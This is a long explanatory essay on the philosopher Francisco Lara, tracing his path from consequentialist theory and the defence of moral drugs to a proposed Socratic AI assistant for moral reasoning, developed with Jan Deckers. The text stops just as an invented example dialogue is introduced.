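# Francisco Lara: a moral philosopher's path from moral bioenhancement to AI

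## Who is Francisco Lara, and what did he work on before moral enhancement?

Francisco Damián Lara Sánchez, who publishes as Francisco Lara, is professor of moral philosophy at the University of Granada in Spain. He works in applied ethics, which applies general moral theories to particular disputes, and for about a decade his main subject has been moral enhancement. Moral enhancement means making people morally better in how they judge, what moves them or how they act. The current debate is usually about doing this with new technologies, from hormones to software. Lara is best known for proposing, with Jan Deckers of Newcastle University, an AI assistant that would question people about their moral reasoning, as Socrates did, and leave the decision to them.

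Lara came to moral enhancement late, after more than twenty years of working mostly on consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on how good its consequences are, and on utilitarianism, the version that counts well-being. He has never dropped either. He started by asking how much a demanding moral theory can require of ordinary people, which leads fairly directly to the question of whether technology could help people meet such demands.

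### Training, posts and research groups

Lara has spent his whole career at the University of Granada. His *Currículum abreviado*, a short CV from September 2023, lists a philosophy degree from Granada in 1987 and a doctorate, cum laude, in 1991. He held a research fellowship from 1987 to 1989 and then became an assistant lecturer. On his website, in *As a researcher*, Lara says his research career started in 1991 with his doctoral thesis, which he finished that year, but his first listed article, on a moral theory of animal rights, came out in 1988.

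After short spells as an associate and then an interim lecturer, he became Profesor Titular, a permanent post roughly equivalent to associate professor, on 4 October 1995. The appointment, in legal, moral and political philosophy, was published in Spain's official gazette, the *Boletín Oficial del Estado*, on 26 October 1995. He held that rank for nearly twenty-eight years. The gazette published the rector's resolution naming him Catedrático, or full professor, on 19 July 2023, and he took up the chair the next day. According to his CV, he has taught fifteen different courses to students of philosophy, law and sociology, and he coordinates a master's programme in AI, ethics and law. The University of Granada's staff page, *Francisco Damián Lara Sánchez*, also lists teaching on the biotechnology degree.

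Lara's CV also lists research stays at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, Cambridge, East Anglia, Memphis, Newcastle and Oxford. At Oxford he visited the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, then led by Julian Savulescu, one of the most prominent defenders of human enhancement. Lara and Deckers write in the introduction to their 2023 collection, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, that their partnership began during Lara's 2017 stay at Newcastle's School of Medicine.

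Since 2004 Lara has directed GETTEC, Granada's research group on technological ethics. The group first worked on stem cell research and the use of biotechnology to enhance human capacities, and later moved to the ethics of AI. He is also a "guarantor researcher" of FiloLab, the university's excellence unit in philosophy, according to the University of Granada's page *Francisco Lara*. His colleague Javier Rodríguez Alcázar directs a wider group on ethics, politics and contemporary conflicts, of which Lara is a member, according to the university's *HUM 828*.

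Neither Lara's CV nor his website gives the length of any of his stays, the dates of any except Newcastle, or the name of his thesis supervisor. His PhilPeople profile still lists him as a senior lecturer and includes books and articles on Heidegger and Marcuse by a different philosopher, Francisco de Lara. The English version of his website wrongly lists Pedro Francés, a Granada colleague with whom he edited a book, as "French, P."

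### Can a consequentialist be loyal?

The thesis became a book in 1995, Lara Sánchez's *La ética consecuencialista frente a los valores personales* ("Consequentialist ethics versus personal values"). The book is about the conflict between the two. Suppose Ana has a free evening, a friend in hospital, and a charity nearby that is short of volunteers. If she would do more good at the charity, a strict consequentialist has to condemn the hospital visit, because any act short of the best available one is wrong. Strict consequentialists also judge what is best impersonally, so Ana's friendship with the patient carries no extra weight.

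Most people think it carries weight. Philosophers call values of this kind agent-relative because they give one person a reason that others lack. Deontological theories, which hold that some duties and prohibitions bind whatever the outcome, can accommodate these values fairly easily. In his thesis, Lara asked whether consequentialism could justify them too, at least to some extent and on its own terms. He returned to the question in a 1992 article on the consequentialist justification of loyalties and in *¿Puede un consecuencialista ser leal?* ("Can a consequentialist be loyal?") in 2000. In 2004 he wrote on whether consequentialism is a morality for saints, in Lara and Francés's volume on contemporary utilitarianism, *Ética sin dogmas*.

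His answer is clearest in *¿Consecuencias, de qué?* ("Consequences of what?"), which tries to explain why utilitarianism has survived so many predictions of its death. (The journal volume is dated 2011, but the article began as a talk in Madrid in April 2013.) Lara thinks the theory appeals to people because it treats morality as ordinary practical reason. If health is good, it makes sense to want more of it, other things being equal, and consequentialists see no reason to think differently about moral goods. The theory also always yields an answer, since even among bad options one is the least bad.

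He raises three objections to this, which he calls devastating. The first is that people cannot foresee consequences with certainty. In an example Lara takes from the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, a man who pulls a stranger from a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 looks like a hero until the stranger turns out to be Hitler. The second is that calculating consequences can be self-defeating. Each person can reason that their own recycling makes no real difference to the climate, whatever everyone else does, and if enough people reason that way, cooperation collapses. The last objection, which critics have written about most, is the one about Ana, along with a darker case of the same kind in which judging acts only by their results may justify framing an innocent person to prevent a riot.

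In reply, Lara first distinguishes the criterion of rightness from the procedure for making decisions. Even if the right act is the one with the best results, it does not follow that people should decide by calculating results. They often lack the time and knowledge to do so, and even with both, they tend to read the evidence in their own favour. Constant calculation will therefore not produce the best outcomes, so the consequentialist criterion itself gives people reason to avoid it.

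If people should not assess each act by its consequences, they must assess something else. The candidates include rules, motives, institutions and virtues, and Lara prefers settled dispositions. These are traits such as honesty, gratitude, family love, loyalty and an aversion to causing pain, which people have absorbed so deeply that they resist acting against them. Right behaviour then mostly comes from the dispositions with the best general effects. Ana visits her friend out of loyalty, for example, and loyalty generally leads to better results than calculating the consequences of each act.

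Lara himself points out that a person can sometimes be quite sure that breaking with a good disposition would do more good. Ignoring this would mean giving up consequentialism, but someone who acted on it every time would no longer have the disposition. He answers by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the everyday level, people treat their dispositions as if they could not be given up. At the critical level, they ask which dispositions are worth having and when an exception is justified.

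This is persuasive as an account of how a consequentialist should live, but less convincing on why friends matter. Ana's loyalty is still justified by its effects on everyone, and the critical level can in principle overrule it. This is roughly what people who object to consequentialism on behalf of friendship were complaining about.

The argument also depends on people staying as they are. Ana is excused from calculating partly because people calculate badly and with a bias towards themselves. If a drug or a device could reduce those failings, that part of her excuse would weaken. Lara noticed this connection, and his 2021 paper *Moral Bioenhancements and the Future of Utilitarianism* begins with the point that early utilitarian demands suited agents very unlike real humans, then turns to recent advances in neurotechnology.

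### Animals, embryos and war

Alongside his theoretical work, Lara wrote about public controversies. He wrote most about animals, with nine publications listed on his CV. The main one is *Sufre, luego importa* ("It suffers, therefore it matters"), a 2015 book with Olga Campos. In a 1999 article he disagreed with the Spanish philosopher Jesús Mosterín, who had argued that growing human compassion would bring animals into the moral community. Lara shared an interest in widening that community but thought compassion a poor foundation for it, partly because of what else it would oblige people to include. He also wrote on bullfighting and Spanish law. Between 2010 and 2012 he published three pieces on embryonic stem cells, including one on whether we should sacrifice embryos to cure people. They were products of a regional project on stem cells that Rodríguez Alcázar led from 2007 to 2010. In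 a 2013 article on killing in war, Lara rejected the usual way of distinguishing soldiers from civilians, which strictly prohibits killing civilians but allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants in self-defence. He proposed another justification for the distinction. Throughout this work he uses much the same method, taking a distinction that most people rely on and asking whether the usual reasons for it hold up.

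### The funded projects

The grants Lara has led show the change of subject more clearly than his publications do. His website lists six, and the sums below come from his CV.

| Project | Dates | Funder | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism as the basis of applied ethics | 2004–2007 | Spanish education and science ministry, with European regional funds | Not listed |
| Ethics and politics of biomedical advances in human enhancement | 2013–2016 | Spanish economy ministry | €23,400 |
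| BIOethAI+: AI and the biotechnology of moral enhancement | 2017–2019 | Spanish economy ministry | €23,670 |
| EthAI+3: moral enhancement through the interactive use of AI | 2020–2023 | Spanish science ministry | €23,776 |
| SocrAI3: ethical aspects of a Socratic virtual assistant | 2021–2023 | Andalusian government, with European regional funds | €45,000 |
| AutAI: AI and human autonomy | 2023–2026 | Spanish science ministry | Not listed |

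Two of the dates differ between sources. The CV lists the biomedical project as ending in December 2015, not 2016. The University of Granada's *Proyectos* dates SocrAI3 from 2020, the year of the funding call, while the CV gives a start date of July 2021.

These are small sums. The four grants with a known size total €115,846, almost exactly what the stem cell project alone received. Lara has worked on one much larger project, SIENNA, a European study of the ethics of new technologies that ran from 2017 to 2021 with just under €4 million. But Philip Brey of the University of Twente led it, according to the University of Granada's record of the project.

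AI first appears in the project titles with BIOethAI+, alongside biotechnology. Three years later, the title no longer mentions biotechnology. Lara had defended drugs for moral improvement as recently as 2017, but by 2020 his group had concluded that changing people's biology was the wrong route. Savulescu still favoured biological methods as well as AI. He was on the BIOethAI+ team, according to the University of Granada's *Inteligencia artificial y biotecnología de mejora moral*, and stayed on for EthAI+3.

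Lara leads AutAI jointly with Blanca Rodríguez López. Its title refers to autonomy, while those of the three projects before it referred to moral enhancement. The University of Granada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy* describes a plan to work out what autonomy is and then use that account to examine three technologies: recommender systems (the software that picks what people see next online), social robots and virtual reality. The project hosted the second Ibero-American Seminar on Technological Ethics in Granada in May 2024. The fourth took place there in June 2026, according to the University of Granada's *IV Seminario Iberoamericano de Ética Tecnológica* (2026).

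### *Más (que) humanos*

In 2021 Lara and Savulescu edited *Más (que) humanos. Biotecnología, inteligencia artificial y ética de la mejora* ("More (than) human: biotechnology, artificial intelligence and the ethics of enhancement"), a collection published by Tecnos in Madrid with a prologue by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. It has twelve chapters, some new and some translated from English. The first part covers human enhancement in general, with chapters on cosmetic enhancement, gene editing and the moral significance of nature.

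The second part is about moral enhancement, and its order happens to follow Lara's own path from bioenhancement to AI. It opens with his paper on oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers have linked to empathy. Antonio Diéguez and Carissa Véliz then argue that people whom technology had made more moral might have fewer ways to do wrong without being any less free. Paloma García Díaz considers neurofeedback, in which people learn to control their own brain waves, as an aid to moral decisions. The last two chapters are about AI. Aníbal Monasterio-Astobiza argues that some decision-making should be automated because human reasoning is limited and biased, and Lara and Deckers present their Socratic assistant in Spanish for the first time.

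In *More (than) Human*, the Uehiro Centre announced the book as filling a gap in the Spanish-language literature. The Centre was hardly neutral, since one of the book's editors directed it, but Jon Rueda's critical note *¿Automatizando la mejora moral humana?* (2023) gives the claim some support. Rueda names only five earlier volumes in Spanish, two general introductions and three books on the ethics, including one by Savulescu and another that Savulescu edited with Nick Bostrom. The book's main addition was its material on AI as a means of moral enhancement, which Rueda singles out as an innovative turn away from biological methods. He also describes Lara's group as the only one in Spain to have won several grants specifically for the ethics of human enhancement. Rueda was then a doctoral researcher at Granada, supported by two of those grants.

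Rueda still criticised the book. Monasterio-Astobiza had argued that humanity has no choice but to keep automating, because only machines can manage the problems of an automated world. Rueda calls this argument circular and too deterministic, since automation could develop in many directions. He also objects to the chapter's use of "moral AI" for systems that help people decide, because the term suggests that the machine itself behaves morally. He proposes "AI for ethics" instead.

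## Why did Lara first defend drugs for moral improvement and then turn to AI?

When Lara published his defence of moral drugs in November 2016, philosophers had been arguing for years about moral bioenhancement, which aims to improve people morally by acting on the body or brain. Tom Douglas had argued in 2008 that people may choose to weaken "counter-moral" emotions, such as racial aversion or an impulse to violence. Ingmar Persson and Savulescu went further in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. They thought that moral instincts formed in small groups could not cope with modern weapons or climate change, and Lara reads them as saying that enhancement should be compulsory. John Harris disagreed with all three. He thought that morality depends on having good reasons, which people get from upbringing, example and reflection, and he saw no virtue in doing right because a drug has adjusted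 your emotions.

Lara's views were at first close to Persson and Savulescu's. Less than two and a half years later, he called it reckless to defend even voluntary bioenhancement.

### The case for moral drugs

In *The ethical imperative of moral enhancement*, Lara Sánchez (2016) argued that using safe substances to improve moral behaviour is ethically required. The first of two substances he considered was serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which are common antidepressants, make more serotonin available by slowing its reabsorption. Lara explains that when the serotonin system works badly, too little reaches the orbitofrontal cortex, a region that regulates emotion, and people may fail to control violent impulses. SSRIs could calm these people. He also cites experiments linking serotonin to cooperation and to sharing money equally.

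The second substance was oxytocin, which plays a part in pair bonding and the care of young. Researchers had given it to volunteers through the nose or intravenously. It helped them read emotions from photographs of the area around the eyes, and in other experiments it made participants more trusting and generous.

Lara first appeals to consistency. Parents, teachers, priests and charities already try to make people kinder, but low rates of volunteering and high rates of corruption and crime suggest they rarely succeed. If a harmless substance could make people kinder more effectively and more cheaply, he sees no good reason to refuse it.

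That only makes the drugs permissible, so Lara borrows an argument from Persson and Savulescu to show that they are required. People respond more readily to one person asking for help at the door than to a famine affecting millions, and they feel much less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause. These habits worked in small groups, where everyone knew everyone else and soon noticed anyone who took shared benefits without contributing, but they work badly against world hunger or climate change. Lara doubts that education can do much to change such deeply rooted habits, and he concludes that using the drugs should be an ethical imperative.

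The evidence Lara cites does not show that drugs would work on the problems he wants to solve, which involve very large numbers of distant strangers. Most of the experiments test how people respond to a face or to a partner in a money game. Some of his own sources also suggest that oxytocin makes people worse at dealing with strangers.

### Side effects, and a first mention of AI

Lara defends using the drugs only if they pose no serious risk to health and someone corrects any effects that make people's behaviour morally worse, by adjusting the dose or combining the drugs with something else.

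One such effect of SSRIs is that calmer people may not fight back when someone is abusing others. Lara would therefore reserve the drugs for people who cannot control their violence. He adds that if readiness to fight were so valuable, we should make gentle people more aggressive, which nobody proposes.

Free riders are a harder problem. If only volunteers become more cooperative, selfish people will have even less reason to do their share. Lara replies that SSRIs could also make people less tolerant of cheats. He cites a 2008 experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues in which one player divided a sum of money and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. On his reading, people on SSRIs rejected more unfair offers. But he has the result backwards. Crockett's team lowered participants' serotonin, and this led them to reject more unfair offers. If anything, the experiment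 suggests that raising serotonin would make people more tolerant of free riders.

Lara considers the side effects of oxytocin more serious. In some studies it made people defensive towards strangers, biased in favour of their own race, more conformist and more willing to lie for their group. Some critics conclude that morality should do without empathy. Lara disagrees, because he thinks taking another person's point of view is the prototype of moral thinking. He would keep empathy and correct it through reasoning, for example by requiring people to justify why they take some individuals into account and not others.

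AI is one of these correctives. Lara cites a 2015 chapter on "moral AI" by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, and describes devices that would warn people when tiredness, hunger, hormone levels or noise might be affecting their judgement. They could also advise people on how to act consistently with their own values, or point out a prejudice. The article discusses AI in only one paragraph, as a way to make the drugs work better.

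### Would the drugs be compulsory?

Up to this point, Lara has assumed that people would take the drugs voluntarily. He then warns that relying on voluntary use could become problematic if failing to enhance everyone would cause enormous harm, and he argues that the dangers are very great. But he never says outright that the state may force anyone to take them.

Lara replies to the objection that *compulsory* use would alienate people from themselves, but his replies mostly describe people who take the drugs voluntarily. He writes that someone who takes these substances in order to change is acting on an ethical conclusion they reached themselves. To the worry that enhanced people would become automatons serving the common good, he responds by drawing on his earlier preference for dispositions over calculation. He argues that the drugs would strengthen a disposition to help without obliging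 anyone to act on it every time.

In the article's conclusion, Lara recommends the drugs as a way to increase autonomy but doesn't settle whether people should be compelled to take them. He calls their use *exigible*, meaning that others can demand it of you, and the English abstract uses "mandatory". Either word could describe a moral duty that no law enforces. But the argument from survival works only if nearly everyone takes the drugs, and it is hard to see how that would happen without compulsion.

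### Three tests for a moral drug

Lara was more cautious in the first of his two 2017 papers. Lara (2017), in *Ethical Requisites for Neuroenhancement of Moral Motivation*, complained that both sides argued about making people morally perfect and treated very different techniques as if they were the same. He proposed three minimal tests that he thought utilitarians, deontologists and virtue ethicists could all accept:

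- **Impartiality:** does the treatment help people imagine themselves in the place of those who suffer serious harm, when they and their own group do not?
- **Consequences:** does it lead to fewer situations of profound harm for many people?
- **Self-determination:** does it respect the person's autonomy and identity?

Savulescu, who read a draft, asked whether a sadist could pass the first test by imagining a victim's pain, yet remain a sadist. Lara accepted that imagination does not guarantee pity, but thought that vividly imagining oneself as the victim would still be a great step forward.

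He then applied the tests to four invented people, assuming in each case that the treatment was safe.

| Person | Treatment | Impartiality | Consequences | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who knows what is right but lacks willpower | Psychotropic drug or electrical stimulation | Passes | Very probably passes | Passes |
| Paul, who becomes violent under stress | SSRIs, brain stimulation or an implant | Passes | Passes | Passes |
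| Peter, who wants to help others but feels too little for them | Oxytocin | Not always: it can increase favouritism | Not always: it can help free riders | Passes, after objections |
| Andrea, who takes advantage of people | SSRIs | Passes | Passes | Passes, after objections |

Ann passes only because her principles are good. Lara notes that the same treatment could help someone else suppress an impulse to help.

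The objections in the last column are that Peter and Andrea would become puppets of whoever enhanced them, or would stop being themselves. Lara replied that moral education also shapes people from outside, often without giving them reasons, and that an adult who chooses a drug arguably has more say than a child has over their upbringing. He also argued that people are not born with a self they must keep for life. Peter and Andrea might feel estranged from themselves for a while, but he expected them to absorb the change. He later reversed most of these views.

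Lara concluded that the treatments could largely count as moral enhancements, but doctors should wait until they could set safe thresholds and adjust the treatment to each person. Robert Hall, a philosopher in Querétaro who belonged to Lara's BIOethAI+ team, wanted more caution. In *Neuro-Enhancement Research*, he proposed interpreting the three tests case by case and adding a precautionary principle.

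### The objection he could not answer

In the second paper, *Oxytocin, Empathy and Human Enhancement* (September 2017), Lara again argued from consistency. We accept medical treatment for people who lack empathy if it improves overall well-being and the patient consents, so we should accept oxytocin for healthy people on the same terms. Lara did not think the distinction between therapy and enhancement could defeat this argument. If two children are equally short, one because of an illness and the other because of short parents, it is hard to see why only the first should get growth hormone.

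He also answered Harris by arguing that knowing what is right does not make people do it, quoting Hume's remark that reason is "perfectly inert". He dealt with favouritism much as he had in 2016, calling that objection "not insurmountable", but he now described the free-rider objection as "unassailable".

This time he worked out the objection in more detail. He divides people into unconditional altruists, free riders and reciprocators, who cooperate as long as others do. The volunteers will be reciprocators, because altruists do not need oxytocin and free riders will not want it. Once enhanced, they stop retaliating against people who exploit them. Free riders then have more victims and face fewer penalties, and some of the remaining reciprocators may become free riders too. Voluntary enhancement would therefore leave everyone worse off. Universal enhancement would avoid this, but it would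 have to be compulsory, and Lara had made consent one of his two requirements.

I think this argument is open to doubt. It rests on a prediction that the extra exploitation would outweigh the extra cooperation, but Lara offers no experiment or model to support it. It also assumes that oxytocin turns people who reciprocate into people who help unconditionally. A year earlier, he had insisted that enhanced people would have only a disposition to help and could still act against it. If so, they could presumably also refuse to help a cheat.

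### From complement to replacement

Lara wrote the oxytocin paper as part of BIOethAI+, and the project's plan shows how he saw AI's role at the time. On its website, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology of Moral Enhancement*, the team says that drugs and devices can change people's moral motivation but sometimes backfire, depending on the person and the context. They conjecture that better knowledge and deliberation could correct this, and propose complementing bioenhancement with "moral info-enhancement". The project expanded this idea from the 2016 article into a research programme.

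Lara's emphasis changed quickly. In February 2018, according to the site's list of talks, he gave a talk in Málaga called "What if Siri became Socratic?" *Neuroethics* received his article with Deckers, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, on 3 October 2018 and published it in February 2019. Lara and Deckers (2019) presented AI as a better alternative to biotechnology. Given how little we know about the biology of moral behaviour and how to influence it safely, they wrote, "it is reckless to defend moral bioenhancement, even if it were voluntary."

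Lara and Deckers list several criticisms of bioenhancement: risks to health, threats to autonomy and identity, help for free riders, and empathy that excludes outsiders. The only source they cite for the list is Lara's own oxytocin paper, in which he had rejected the criticisms about identity and excluding outsiders. They add a criticism of their own, that morality takes more than trust and a willingness to cooperate, since people also have to interpret situations, deliberate well and have reasons for what they do. This view is closer to Harris's, although Lara and Deckers still think he pays too little attention to motivation.

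Lara's position changed less than the word "reckless" suggests. In 2016 he argued that moral drugs would be required *if* they were safe. In 2019 he and Deckers said that nobody knew how to use them safely, which is consistent with the 2016 claim. Lara needed a different argument to reject moral drugs even if they were safe.

### The argument from autonomy

In June 2021, Lara argued in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* that bioenhancement usually erodes autonomy, and that an intervention that erodes autonomy cannot count as moral enhancement.

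Lara first sets aside a well-known version of this complaint, Harris's argument that people need the "freedom to fall", meaning the ability to do wrong. In reply, Savulescu and Persson imagined the God Machine, an intelligent computer that lets people act freely unless they would cause great harm or injustice. They argue that people would have fewer options but would still act freely, since we do not think someone too decent to consider cruelty is less free than a cruel person. Lara agrees. The comparison works well for people who would never have attempted anything terrible, but less well for someone the machine has to stop.

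Lara uses "autonomy" to mean self-determination. People are autonomous when they have reflected on their values, accept them as their own, and have the resolve and self-control to act on them. He thinks bioenhancement can damage autonomy even when people consent to it, for two reasons.

The first reason is that a direct change to the emotions bypasses reasoning. In cognitive therapy or adult education, people can think about the changes as they happen, accept some and reject others, or leave. When a drug alters someone's nervous system to make them more altruistic, they receive the change passively. The second reason is that people need to fit changes in themselves into a coherent life story, and a sudden biological change can break that story. Lara cites studies of patients who had deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes in the brain. Some struggled to accept their new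 selves and became depressed.

These are close to the objections he had dismissed in 2017. He argued then that education and drugs were comparable ways of shaping a person from outside, and that feelings of estrangement would pass. His new position is more plausible about education, at least for adults, but he applies it too broadly. We can learn little about a nasal spray from brain surgery, and Lara himself pointed out in 2017 that people can stop taking oxytocin at any moment.

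Lara considers two replies. One is that some interventions would help people deliberate. Savulescu and Persson imagine a pill that gives a selfish person a clearer view of others but leaves the decision and the effort to them. Lara answers that this would require fine-tuning emotions to each individual and situation, which science will not be able to do soon. This answer is only temporary, because in giving it Lara concedes that a good enough pill might be compatible with autonomy.

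The other reply is that bioenhancement might reduce people's autonomy somewhat but still be worth it, because more moral people would make life better for many others. Lara says he will not assess this, and instead asks whether AI could bring the same benefits without the loss of autonomy or the risks of biotechnology.

For a consequentialist, the most important question is whether the harm bioenhancement does to autonomy outweighs its benefits. Lara has shown that the harm is serious, but not that it outweighs the benefits, and he does not treat autonomy as an absolute barrier. He values it partly because it contributes to well-being. The benefits might be huge if he was right in 2016 about hunger, climate change and terrorism. Turning to AI lets him avoid weighing autonomy against welfare only if AI can do roughly as much good as the drugs, and Lara and Deckers had already admitted that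 AI cannot directly correct the motivational failings the drugs were supposed to treat.

### How complete was the turn?

Lara never stopped writing about bioenhancement. In October 2018, the month *Neuroethics* received his article with Deckers, he gave two talks on the subject at a conference in Ferrol, both of which became papers. One was about bioenhancing psychopathic offenders, and the other was about whether bioenhancement would mean the decline of utilitarianism.

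In *Moral bioenhancements and the future of utilitarianism* (2021), Lara asks whether utilitarians should accept enhancements that overcome some human limitations and, if so, how far this would undermine the defence of consequentialism he had relied on for decades. The second question is awkward for him because those limitations were part of Ana's excuse for not calculating. The paper also shows that he still considered bioenhancement worth debating, two years after calling it reckless to defend.

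He went further with offenders. In *Biomejora moral de delincuentes psicópatas* ("Moral bioenhancement of psychopathic offenders"), Lara asked whether it is ethical to rehabilitate them with biotechnology. He developed an answer in an English article on neurorehabilitation, which PhilPeople dates to 2022. In that article he adopts a consequentialism that aims at the widest possible freedom for everyone rather than at well-being, and he compares three policies: banning neurotechnological treatment of offenders, allowing it with consent, and imposing it.

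Lara argues that allowing treatment with the offender's consent is better than banning it, because successful treatment would spare offenders the damage of prison and protect their potential victims. He also thinks voluntary treatment is better than forced treatment in most cases. Forced treatment threatens the freedom to decide what kind of person to be, which matters more than the freedom of movement that prisoners lose. There are also other ways to rehabilitate people, and Lara contrasts reoffending rates of up to 60% in the United States with no more than 20% in Norway.

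But he would allow safe treatment, even against the offender's will, for some severe psychopaths whose biology strongly disposes them to crime and whom education does not help. He limits this exception to people with a reliable diagnosis, while acknowledging that current methods of diagnosis are unreliable. The possible treatments include oxytocin to increase empathy and SSRIs to reduce aggression, the same two drugs as in 2016.

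Lara says such treatment could make these offenders more autonomous by giving them the self-control and empathy that most people already have. He also says it would be equivalent to therapy, although in 2017 he had argued that the distinction between therapy and enhancement did not matter morally. His turn to AI therefore applies mainly to people with ordinary moral failings. For a small group of offenders he still accepts biological methods, and he no longer insists on consent, which he had refused to give up in the oxytocin paper.

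## What did Lara and Jan Deckers propose, and how would it work?

Users would talk aloud to Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. A user would suggest a solution to a moral problem. The assistant would ask for reasons and point out errors of fact, meaning or logic, and the user would revise the solution or defend it. Lara and Deckers wanted people to learn to reason better, not just to reach better decisions while using the assistant.

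### How the partnership began

Deckers is a bioethicist whose interests include animal ethics, ecology and reproduction as well as AI. He and Lara recall that both had long been interested in enhancing people with biotechnology, and that both saw significant problems with it. This simplifies Lara's position a little, since he had called moral drugs an ethical imperative the year before they started working together.

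They began the article during Lara's 2017 visit to Newcastle. Lara was already speaking publicly about AI, and the BIOethAI+ website, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology of Moral Enhancement*, lists a talk on AI and moral enhancement in Zagreb that June. On that website, Socrates first appears in the title of a talk Lara gave the following February in Málaga, at a workshop with Nicholas Agar. The article, already online, appeared in print in 2020. Lara then developed the assistant on his own, while Deckers worked on what "artificial" and "unnatural" mean. From 2022 to 2024, Deckers also led a project with Koji Tachibana of Chiba University on how AI might improve moral decisions in health care, according to Newcastle University's *Opportunities & News* (2022).

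Both the joint article and Lara's 2021 follow-up are conceptual. Neither includes a test of a system, and all their predictions about users are conjecture. A researcher who had analysed the idea said in Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People* that nobody had developed it commercially, although some companies had contacted Lara.

### Why not let the machine decide?

Lara and Deckers distinguish three ways of using AI to make people more moral. In exhaustive enhancement, a machine makes the moral decisions and people carry them out. In auxiliary enhancement, people tell the machine what they value and it works out advice from those values. In the third, which Lara and Deckers propose, a Socratic assistant asks people questions instead.

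Exhaustive enhancement could work directly, for example through a brain implant that controls what people do, or indirectly, through a machine or government that penalises anyone who disobeys. Its supporters expect machines to work out what is right impartially, consistently and without fatigue. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went much further and argued that humans should bring about their own extinction and leave the Earth to ethical robots.

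Lara and Deckers raise five objections. The first is that designers would have to choose a moral theory, and people disagree about which one is right. Letting users choose between a utilitarian and a deontological machine would make this worse, because they would hand over the reasoning that might have led them to agree. Having the machine learn from people's actual judgements wouldn't avoid the problem, because those differ too. When researchers at MIT asked more than two million people what driverless cars should do in moral dilemmas, the answers varied significantly between cultures.

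The second objection is that designers make mistakes and hardware fails. A supporter might reply that a morally superior machine would correct its own faults. Lara and Deckers answer that computers cannot make moral judgements at all, which is their most contested claim.

They illustrate it with a man called Geoff, who grew up eating mussels every Friday and thinks there is nothing wrong with it. He finds some mussels on an island beach and cooks them. A computer could copy his reasoning: people may kill mussels to eat them, Geoff is a person, so Geoff may do it too. But the computer would apply the principle of consistency only because someone had programmed it to. Consistency is not good by definition, so somebody has to judge that it is good, and Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could.

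In a second version, the animals only look like mussels and belong to a species no human has seen before. Geoff decides to cook them anyway, but he could still notice something that changes his mind. Lara and Deckers imagine the animals saying "cook me" to him as they are about to go into boiling water. They argue that a computer would keep applying criteria that someone had fixed in advance, because it lacks the emotional sensitivity to respond to what is new. They know of no computer that is at all sensitive to human interests.

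This is the weakest of the five objections. The claim about criteria fixed in advance comes from a 1990s book by the physicist Roger Penrose, and by 2019 machine-learning systems routinely picked out features that no programmer had specified. Lara and Deckers also point out that children often reject their parents' morals without any programming, but they assume that nothing people build could do the same. They may be right that moral judgement requires feeling, but a machine without feelings might still give good advice.

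The fourth objection is about moral progress. Many people in the nineteenth century accepted slavery, and a machine running on their values would have left no room for anyone to challenge slavery. Finally, Lara and Deckers think that handing over moral decisions would destroy morality. People who cannot tell right from wrong would be obeying the machine on blind faith, and people who can would lose the skill through lack of practice. This last objection holds even if machines are excellent moral judges, so the case against exhaustive enhancement does not depend on the mussel example.

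### Advisers that start from the user's values

Savulescu, Lara's colleague on BIOethAI+, co-wrote both of the auxiliary proposals that Lara and Deckers criticise. In his proposal with Hannah Maslen, users choose values from a list and rank them, and the system recommends what to do. In his proposal with Alberto Giubilini, users choose a version of the adviser that suits their outlook. A Catholic could pick one that Catholic moral experts designed. The adviser then works out what an ideal observer with that outlook would recommend. Such an observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all at once, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent.

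Lara and Deckers think both designs leave users too passive. Once people have entered their values, they only have to accept or reject the advice. They don't need to understand how the advice follows from those values, so if the machine broke down, they might decide no better than before.

Their other objection is that neither system encourages people to question the values they started with. Users could change these values at any time, but Lara and Deckers expect few would, especially if they thought the advice came from a reliable machine. Savulescu and Maslen had conceded that their system might encourage deference more than reflection.

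Both objections are guesses about how people would behave. Someone who watched an adviser draw an ugly conclusion from their own ranking might well change the ranking. The objections also give learning to judge well priority over acting well now, which is surprising for a consequentialist like Lara. If an auxiliary adviser led people to do much more good immediately, he would have to weigh that against the slower benefits of moral education.

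### The six functions of the Socratic assistant

In Plato's dialogues, Socrates compares himself to a midwife who helps other people give birth to their own ideas. Lara and Deckers keep Socrates' questioning but drop Plato's theory that people are remembering truths from earlier lives. In their proposal, the user always suggests the first solution and has the final say.

They found some models in older teaching software. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns in an accident and insisted that doctors stop treating him. Users watched interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. From time to time the program asked whether doctors should let him die, and then offered another perspective that might change the user's mind. Lara and Deckers wanted a more ambitious assistant with six functions:

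- **Empirical support:** Facts cannot fully prove a moral judgement, but they can refute one that rests on a false premise. The assistant would check users' factual claims against large databases.
- **Conceptual clarity:** The assistant would warn users when a word has more than one meaning. Dictionaries would help with this, but designers would also need experts in ethics, because words like "death", "guilt" and "person" carry moral assumptions.
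- **Logic:** The assistant would expose invalid arguments, either by setting them out formally or by comparing them with common fallacies. It would also check whether a user's judgements fit together.
- **Ethical plausibility:** Users would hear what the main ethical theories imply about their problem. Since valid arguments can lead to foolish conclusions, the assistant would also tell them when they had moved far from common sense or the law.
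- **Personal limits:** Sensors would monitor the user's body and surroundings, and the assistant would give the kind of warnings about tiredness or noise that Lara had described in 2016.
- **Carrying out the decision:** Once the user had decided, the assistant would suggest how best to act on it. The model here is clinical software that combines a patient's symptoms and history to suggest a diagnosis and treatment.

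To illustrate the logic function, the article describes a user who justifies one act by saying it serves everyone's happiness, and another by appealing to respect for people, regardless of the effect on everyone's happiness. The article does not include a conversation, so the following one is invented.

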